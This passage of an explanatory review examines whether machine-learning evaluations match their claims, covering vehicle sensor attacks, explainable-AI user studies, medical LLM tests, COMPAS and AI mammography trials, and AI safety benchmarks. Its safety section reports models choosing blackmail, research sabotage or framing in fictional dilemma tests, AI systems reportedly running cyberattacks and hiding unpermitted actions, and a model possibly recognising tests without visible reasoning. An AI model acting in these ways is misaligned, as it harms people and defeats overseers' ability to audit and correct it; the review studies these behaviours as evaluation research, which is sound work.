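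In *SoK*, a newer survey of how errors spread through a vehicle, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. They write that earlier surveys rarely assessed the full path from a fooled sensor to physical harm. For each attack, two experts separately mapped the sequence of errors needed to make the vehicle do something dangerous, then compared their maps.

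Their example is an attacker who uses laser pulses to make a car's lidar (a laser sensor) detect a vehicle that isn't there. Making the false vehicle appear close enough to cause hard braking is difficult with current sensors, but the attacker could instead place a moving one further away. The car's software might then predict a collision and brake. In the stop-sign tests, the rest of the car corrected the detector's errors, but here it would make them worse. Testing a component alone can therefore underestimate an attack as well as overestimate it.

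Some researchers now treat system-level tests as necessary. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the re-test by Wang, Luo and colleagues as a central reason for running attacks on physical hardware, where the vehicle's actions affect what its sensors record next. *AD²* (2026) does the same in simulation for cars in which a single model turns camera images into driving decisions. The paper compares how these cars drive with and without an attack, and calls tests on recorded data insufficient.

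## Are papers that invoke doctors and judges tested with people or patients?

In the stop-sign tests, the rest of the system was mostly software that tracked objects and planned the car's path. When a doctor or a judge uses a model's output to make a decision, that person is part of the system, so a system-level test needs human participants.

This question matters especially in explainable AI, which develops methods to show people why a model gave its answer. A common example is the saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, give the usual reasons for such work: models now play a part in medical diagnosis, credit scoring, court cases and hiring, and the people affected often can't understand how the models reach their decisions. If an explanation is meant to help a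 doctor, the obvious test is whether doctors decide better with it than without it.

### Two counts of human studies

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a research database, for titles and abstracts with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 had signs of a human study in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no test with people, and 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, had one.

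A year later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, reported a rate of 11 percent.

| | Suh and colleagues | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the papers came from | Journals, conferences and preprints in Scopus | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
| How they selected papers on explainability | A phrase in the title or abstract | A keyword in the abstract, then a language model's judgement that explainability was the main subject |
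| How they found human studies | Words in the title or abstract, then a reading of the matches | A language model's answer to whether the paper claimed a user study with real people |
| Papers | 18,254 | 617 |
| Share with a human study | 0.7% | 11% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams looked for human studies. Suh and colleagues counted all 18,001 papers that failed their second search as having no human study, without checking them. To pass, an abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" wasn't on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 20 radiologists" would have failed.

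Many papers with user studies don't mention them in their abstracts. Müller (2024) found this so often when reviewing experiments on saliency maps for *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that she checked full texts for part of her search. In about half of the publications she included, the user study was an add-on to a technical paper.

We can work out how much the unchecked papers matter. If a share *h* of them contain a human study, the true rate is

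(128 + 18,001 × *h*) / 18,254

If *h* is 10 percent, the true rate is 10.6 percent, almost the same as in the newer count, so the 0.7 percent figure is best read as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues note that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, the rate would still be only 7 percent.

Their more reliable finding is that 46 percent of the papers they checked, the 237 on-topic papers whose title or abstract suggested human involvement, did not test the method with people. Some only compared a model's output with labels people had provided earlier.

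Another weakness of the 11 percent figure is that the language model behind it was probably checked on only one or two answers about user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions about papers by hand and agreed with the model on 88 percent, but those 25 were drawn from a survey with 20 different questions. If the model found 90 percent of the real user studies and wrongly reported one in 5 percent of the other papers, the correction for classifier errors given earlier would put the true share at about 7 percent.

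The rate also depends on the venue. In smaller samples from 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about 19 percent of explainability papers at CVPR and 20 percent at ACL. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Suh and colleagues cite an older review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five tested with users. A reasonable estimate for the main AI conferences is between a tenth and a fifth.

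Neither team recorded whom each paper's explanations were for, so the counts don't show how often a paper's evaluation failed to match its intended users. About 19 percent of the papers in the newer sample were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Both teams make exceptions for scientific work that would not cover a paper promising to help doctors. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt mechanistic interpretability from their criticism if its main goal is scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues accept that a paper using explanations to make a scientific discovery may not need a user study, since experts can check the discovery directly.

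### Who takes part, and what they do

When researchers test with people, they seldom recruit the kind of people they wrote about. Suh and colleagues found that in many papers, college students tested explanations meant for doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. Several papers included only two or three experts, and 13 of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. In many papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one.

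Müller's review covers 68 user studies that measured how well people performed a task with saliency maps. At least 62 percent recruited laypeople, and only 9 percent recruited experts in the subject of the images. Most of the studies used everyday pictures that anyone can classify. These studies can show whether people understand the highlighting, but a radiologist looking for a faint shadow has a harder task and much more training.

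The results also give little reason to assume that an explanation will help. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit, 30 percent found worse performance and 70 percent found no effect. The percentages overlap because a study could find different effects on different tasks or measures. Müller notes that saliency maps often made people trust a model more without helping them work better with it. This could be dangerous in a hospital, since a doctor who trusts a model more may also accept more of its mistakes.

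Researchers often use automated measures instead of testing explanations with people. The most common measure is faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes. In the sample from Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56 percent of papers claimed to test it. Faithfulness is worth testing because an unfaithful explanation could mislead even an expert. But it is a poor measure of usefulness, as Müller reports that automated scores typically differ from the results of user studies.

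### Exam questions and patient records

Medical researchers have run many tests of language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but most didn't use data from real patient care. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 1, 2022 and February 19, 2024, and found that only 5 percent used such data. The rest used material such as medical exam questions, invented cases and questions written by experts.

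The most common task, used in 44.5 percent of studies, was a test of medical knowledge. Nearly all studies (95.4 percent) measured accuracy, 4.6 percent looked at practical deployment issues, and 1.2 percent measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

An exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected and usually has one right answer, whereas a patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory, and someone has to decide what to ask next. Even a model that handles the record well may not help the clinic. When researchers gave clinicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, the clinicians used 20 percent of the drafts on average. Their burnout scores improved but they saved no time, and an accuracy score could not have predicted either result.

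Newer reviews of single specialties report higher shares of real data. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies, of which 45 (24 percent) used real patient data and 94 (50 percent) did not. The other 48 gave too little detail to tell, so the true share could be from 24 to 50 percent. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* covers 31 studies, of which 32 percent used real patient data.

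These figures may reflect progress since early 2024, but they don't establish it, because they come from particular specialties and the reviewers may have defined patient data differently. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* supports a change more directly, reporting that studies of past clinical records and some prospective tests in real care are beginning to appear.

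Testing a model on patient data is also very different from testing it with patients. Most of the infectious disease studies with real data were retrospective: researchers ran the model on old records after doctors had made their decisions. This matches the claim better than an exam does, because the records come from real patients. But no doctor saw the model's advice, and it couldn't affect anyone's treatment.

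### Risk scores without judges

Researchers who develop methods to make models fairer have often used criminal justice as an example. COMPAS is commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and criminal records for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica reported that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

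The data soon became a standard benchmark. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on it to predict who will be arrested again within two years, then show that their method narrows the gap between racial groups without losing much accuracy.

Michelle Bao and colleagues criticised this practice in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), arguing that researchers treated the data as a generic test and ignored how courts use risk scores. An arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, partly because it depends on where police patrol. A judge setting bail must also consider whether the defendant will return to court, which a prediction of rearrest doesn't cover. Judges can also overrule a score, so making the scores fairer may not change who goes to jail.

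Kosuke Imai and colleagues have since tested a different risk score with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varying whether the judge received the score in each case. They reported in 2023 that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The study covered only one court and one score, but a claim about fairer courts needs this kind of evidence, which the COMPAS dataset cannot provide.

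### A trial that fits its claim

Breast cancer screening provides a good example of a matching test. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which takes a lot of their time. AI developers say their software could reduce this work without missing more cancers.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

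| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with AI should be no more than 20 percent higher than without it. The observed rate was 12 percent lower (ratio 0.88, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the standard. An interim analysis had already found that it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. These results support the claim that the software can save work without missing many more cancers.

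The results of the AI mammography trial don't show that AI prevents interval cancers. The 12 percent reduction could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41), and the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an article based on material from *The Lancet*, presents a reduction as established, but the trial's abstract reports the lower counts of aggressive and advanced cancers only "descriptively".

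The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but most of it came from detecting cancers that would probably not have appeared as interval cancers. Radiologists with AI detected 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4 percent. Some of the additional cancers may be dangerous tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, when they were harder to treat. Others may never have caused harm, and treating them would not have helped the women. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

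### What old mammograms can't show

Running software on stored images is much easier. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* did this with 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, more than twice the number of participants in the Swedish trial. The researchers compared a commercial AI system with the radiologists' original readings and calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced the first of the two readers.

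The study's data and metric fit the purpose well. But the second radiologist made her decision without the AI system, so the study can't show how working with it would have changed her judgement. She might have looked harder at an area it highlighted, or paid less attention to everything else.

Old records also don't always show whether a woman had cancer. The Danish researchers counted a woman as having cancer if a tissue sample confirmed it, and as healthy if she was not diagnosed with cancer for 24 months. If the AI system had flagged a slow-growing tumour that both radiologists missed and that nobody found for three years, the study would have counted this correct warning as a false alarm. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could act on such a warning and call the woman back for more tests.

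With about 53,000 women randomly assigned to each group, factors such as age and the scanners used should be nearly equal across groups. If a hospital instead compared its cancer rates before and after installing the software, new scanners or an older population could explain the difference.

A trial tests how doctors use the software as much as the software itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes three prospective trials that used AI in different ways. Cancer detection was 29 percent higher in the Swedish trial and 13.8 percent higher in a Korean study where a single radiologist read each mammogram with AI support. In a third trial, where AI replaced one of two radiologists, it was 4 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The review averages the three results but advises against using the average because the trials addressed different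 questions.

### What such a trial costs

The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published the full results in January 2026, and commercial software can change a lot in that time. They tested only one AI system, with one type of mammography machine, in one country and with fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere might get different results.

Trials of rare outcomes have to be very large. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the interval cancer rates in the two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

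*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With the Swedish rates of 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, *n* is about 590,000, so a trial would need over a million women to establish a true 12 percent reduction. The researchers needed far fewer to answer their main question because they only had to rule out a large increase.

England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is only about £14 per woman, presumably because the health service would have screened most of them anyway, but the total is still far beyond the budget of a typical machine learning paper. Few researchers would propose such a trial for a method they had just invented.

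Even these trials use a surrogate outcome. Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but the Swedish researchers counted interval cancers, which are often more aggressive than those detected at screening. Counting deaths would take a bigger trial and many more years.

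## Do AI safety benchmarks measure safety?

The mammography trial counted cancers that doctors could confirm. AI safety researchers have no such count for many harms, such as a model deceiving its users or helping someone build a weapon. They often rely instead on safety benchmarks, which score how safely a model responds to questions or scenarios. A higher score may mean that a model is safer, but it may also mean that the model is more capable in general or that its developer trained it on similar cases.

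### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks follow their general capability. They first needed a single capability score for each model. For their main results, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

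A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its rescaled results. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the result of model *i* on benchmark *j*, then

capability scoreᵢ = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard method that spreads the models' scores as widely as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so this single score captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the results. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

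The researchers then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. ρ ranges from −100 percent for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones.

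| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
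| Human Jailbreaks | Resists people's attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability. They found similar results when they replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used to train each model.

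To judge what counts as a high correlation, they point out that pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5 percent on average. This baseline is a little too low, because an overall score is less noisy than any single benchmark and therefore correlates better with everything. A fairer baseline is the typical correlation between a capability benchmark and the overall capability score. The score captures 70.8 percent of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, which is its average squared correlation with them, so the typical correlation is about √0.708, or 84 percent. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still correlate with the score at about this level. Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that Ren and colleagues also class as highly correlated, is well below it at 62.1 percent.

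The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for Discrim-Eval's 33.2 percent runs from slightly below zero to about 65 percent, and it would be wider if it accounted for several models coming from the same family. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are still much too large to be chance. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, however, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues think that some older robustness tests measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do.

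### What a high correlation shows

If a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a developer can probably raise the score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. This makes safetywashing easy to do, even by accident. Safetywashing is presenting work as safety research when it does no more for safety than general progress in capabilities does.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions about people from different social groups. In half of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. Scores on this half had a −37.3 percent correlation with capability. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so a model mostly needs to read well, and the correlation was 76.8 percent. BBQ's creators included the second half for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on it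 as a measure of safety.

The choice of metric can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that reports confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that always reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that always reports 70 percent and is right 90 percent of the time is badly calibrated, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.13 because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a metric based only on the first term. Ren and colleagues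 accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy may hardly change, but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer for its users, even if the improvement came entirely from more training data. Ren and colleagues partly accept this point. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and correlates with capability, they expect the property to improve as models do, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain. Their argument is therefore mainly about where extra research would help most.

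Even for setting research priorities, the correlation isn't enough, because ranks don't show the size of an improvement. If five models, in order of increasing capability, gave dangerous advice in 50, 49, 48, 47 and 46 percent of cases, the correlation would be perfect, but waiting for better models would be a poor plan. For this reason, Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply safety scores rise with capability. They add that progress in capabilities can raise total risk even while it improves truthfulness, since it also increases models' knowledge of weapons.

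A low correlation isn't evidence of a good benchmark either, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria: benchmarks of the same property should agree with each other, and they should agree less with benchmarks of other properties. Ren and colleagues mostly tested the second. To trust a measure of honesty, we would also want to know whether other honesty benchmarks rank the same models in a similar order.

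### Unclear definitions and unrealistic tasks

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still have poor construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of what it claims to test. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Most were about general abilities such as reasoning, and 8.1 percent were about alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend.

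Authors defined what they were measuring for 78.2 percent of the benchmarks, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so about 59 percent of the benchmarks had either no definition or a contested one. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, including those meant to measure "harmlessness". People disagree about what is harmful, so authors can't always avoid a contested definition, but they can state which one they chose.

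Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent of papers included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Hutchinson and colleagues found that significance tests were about as rare in papers on models.

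Bean and colleagues explain how a convenient source of questions can mislead. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse exams that students take without a calculator, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a safety benchmark made of short, openly harmful requests may not predict how a model handles a long conversation where the harm is harder to spot.

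These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (average kappa of 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, and developers may rely on some of those before releasing a model.

### Common faults in 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) covers only safety benchmarks, defined broadly enough to include fairness and privacy. It compares 210 of them with the practice of safety engineers, who consider both the likelihood and the severity of a harm.

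| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 89% |
| Covers only risks that researchers already know and understand | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges instead of longer conversations | 68% |
| Doesn't come with a statement of which risks it leaves out | 66% |
| Isn't grounded in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 62% |

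Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and just 14 papers gave a principled reason for their scale. On the other benchmarks, a rude answer and useful advice on making a weapon could each count as one failure. Of the papers, 94 percent acknowledged some uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

Some of these features are also strengths. Fixed test data let researchers compare models on the same questions, and a pass-or-fail result is reasonable when any failure would be serious. They become faults when someone treats the score as an estimate of how safe a model will be in use. Yu and colleagues added benchmarks until new ones stopped revealing new kinds of problem, at about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to find the kinds of problem that exist, but percentages from a random sample would better estimate how common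 each one is.

Their checklist turns ten recommendations into nearly 40 items for people who design benchmarks. Among other things, designers should:

- list the risks they excluded and the conditions of use they assumed
- report confidence intervals and test whether rewording the prompts changes the scores
- justify any severity scale
- say whether the prompts came from real users, researchers or a language model
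- ask the people whom a harm affects whether the scenarios resemble what they experience

Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmful requests. It did well on defining harm because its categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its creators also checked their automated judge against human judgments (kappa = 0.86). But they reported refusal rates without confidence intervals, tested only single exchanges and used a language model to write most of the prompts. A developer could use AIR 2024 to compare how models respond to a wide range of prohibited requests, but not to estimate how often users will receive harmful answers.

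### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also raise a safety score by training a model on cases that resemble the benchmark. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines the effects of such training. It uses three tests built on fictional dilemmas. In each, a model has a goal and an opportunity to pursue it through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took that opportunity in 22 percent of cases on average.

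The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which an AI behaved well. In another version, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. They then tried a quite different dataset, "difficult advice", in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The sizes below are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
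|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models had the same score on these tests, but they differed in how safely they behaved on the researchers' broader automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result.

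Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained partly on dilemmas like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which it had not trained on them, scored 0 percent on the same tests. But in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

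Kutasov and colleagues believe that difficult advice works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour. In the last step of producing that data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, so advice on dilemmas was not enough and the quality of the answers mattered. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Few if any of these concerned blackmail, but the training reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

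These results all come from one company's models, and the audit is a set of artificial tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their evaluations don't detect. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason to ask how a developer obtained a good score. A good score is much better evidence of safety when the benchmark resembles nothing in the training data than when the developer trained for it.

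### How far do improvements carry over?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes some methods that generalized well, but it suggests that such success is not yet routine.

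Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The aim was to improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also reduced the problem they targeted on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

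Optimising for benchmarks can therefore produce improvements that carry over. This result may differ from Anthropic's earlier one because a method has to be more general to do well on several benchmarks than on one type of dilemma. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that researchers can already measure fairly well, and might have less success with others. In its summary of the study, Anthropic warns that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and notes that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

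### Scores and behaviour in use

Nobody appears to have directly compared models' safety benchmark scores with how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use. The nearest attempt is a calculation by Yu and colleagues, who combined benchmark results with data on what people ask chatbots:

estimated rate in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that type

On AIR 2024, GPT-4 Turbo refused 65.3 percent of requests about sexual content and 68.2 percent of those about violence and extremism, which makes the two risks look similar. In WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.93 percent of requests and violence and extremism 0.79 percent. Combining these figures gives an estimated rate of about 21 harmful answers per 1,000 requests for sexual content, eight times the rate of about 2.5 for violence and extremism.

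This is an improvement on the raw score, but it assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which is what we would want to check. WildChat's users may also differ from other chatbot users. And the calculation ignores severity, so we can't use it to judge which of the two types of harmful answer matters more.

In a second example, Yu and colleagues included severity by estimating the yearly cost of copyright claims against a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. They multiplied a benchmark failure rate by rough figures for how often users try to get around a model's safeguards, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit, how many requests the chatbot receives and how much courts award. They estimated a cost of about $10,000. Using an unusually small or large award instead of a typical one changes the estimate to about $100 or $1 million, so the benchmark score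 alone does very little to determine the cost.

Developers could check directly whether models with better benchmark scores fail less often in use by sampling conversations from several released models and counting failures as the benchmark defines them. Privacy would limit who could do this, and rare failures would require very large samples. Incident reports can show what a benchmark ought to cover. Lindsey, for example, mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. But we can't calculate a failure rate from such reports without knowing how many times the models could have misbehaved but didn't.

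Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only what a model writes may then be unable to tell whether it behaved well for good reasons or because it recognised a test.

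## When is a simplified test good enough evidence?

Almost any new machine learning method should go through a simple test before a trial with patients. Researchers have far more ideas than anyone could try in a hospital, and a simple test can show which ones are worth the expense.

### The case for surrogate tests

Benchmarks began partly as a remedy for exaggerated promises. In 1966, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. DARPA, the US defence agency that funded much of this research, later struggled to tell whether such projects were making progress. In the late 1980s, it had researchers work on shared datasets and scored their systems on unseen examples, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025).

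A shared test helps isolate causes. If two methods learn from the same pictures and one scores higher, the method probably explains the difference, as long as the researchers tuned both equally well. A hospital trial would also measure how doctors reacted to each method, so a disappointing result might not show what went wrong.

Surrogate tests are also cheap, and misclassifying a test image endangers nobody. Medical researchers use surrogate outcomes for similar reasons. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2022) notes that these outcomes make trials shorter, smaller and less costly.

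Screening methods with a benchmark can greatly reduce the number of trials a hospital runs. Suppose that 10 of 100 new methods would help the hospital, and that 80 percent of those 10 and 20 percent of the other 90 pass the benchmark. Then 26 methods pass, and 8 of them would help. The hospital runs 26 trials instead of 100, and its success rate rises from 10 to 31 percent, although it misses two helpful methods. If helpful and useless methods passed at the same rate, the success rate would stay at 10 percent.

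Authors who test only a simplified stand-in for the real task can still usefully name a distant goal, such as safer diagnosis. Naming the goal explains why they chose to work on noisy images and helps medical researchers find the method.

### What a surrogate has to do

Plausible surrogate measures have sometimes misled medical researchers. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1989 and 1992, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended but increased deaths from arrhythmia, according to *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*.

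Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for now commonly distinguish three levels of evidence for a surrogate, which *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes. Each has a rough equivalent in machine learning:

| Evidence | In medicine | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The surrogate is on the path from the disease to the outcome | Both tests seem to need the same ability |
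| Association | Patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes | Models with higher scores make fewer errors in use |
| Matching effects | Treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome | Methods that raise the score also reduce errors in use |

A paper that proposes a new method needs evidence that methods ranking higher on the simplified test also rank higher on the outcome it stands in for, including for new methods and new settings. This condition did not hold when researchers scored out-of-distribution detectors on catching errors, or when researchers tested the stop-sign attacks on a whole car.

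Here is an invented example with four methods for finding pneumonia on X-rays. Hospital 1 has 90 percent of the patients with pneumonia and hospital 2 has the other 10 percent.

| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Missed per 100 cases, hospital 1 | Missed per 100 cases, hospital 2 | Missed per 100 cases, both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 8 | 30 | 10.2 |
| B | 94% | 10 | 24 | 11.4 |
| C | 92% | 13 | 19 | 13.6 |
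| D | 90% | 15 | 14 | 14.9 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of methods in opposite order) / (all pairs)

The four methods form six pairs, and at hospital 1 all six are in the same order as on the benchmark, so τ is 1. At hospital 2, all six are reversed, so τ is −1. In the combined figures τ is 1, because hospital 1 has most of the patients. Someone who looked only at the combined figures would recommend method A to hospital 2, where it misses twice as many cases as method D.

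A simplified test must also give more weight to more harmful errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. One method misses 25 of them and raises 15 false alarms, for an accuracy of 96 percent. Another misses 5 and raises 55 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94 percent. If a missed case does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 25*c* + 15 for the first method and 5*c* + 55 for the second. The second method therefore does less harm whenever *c* is greater than 2, even though it is less accurate.

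### Rankings often carry over

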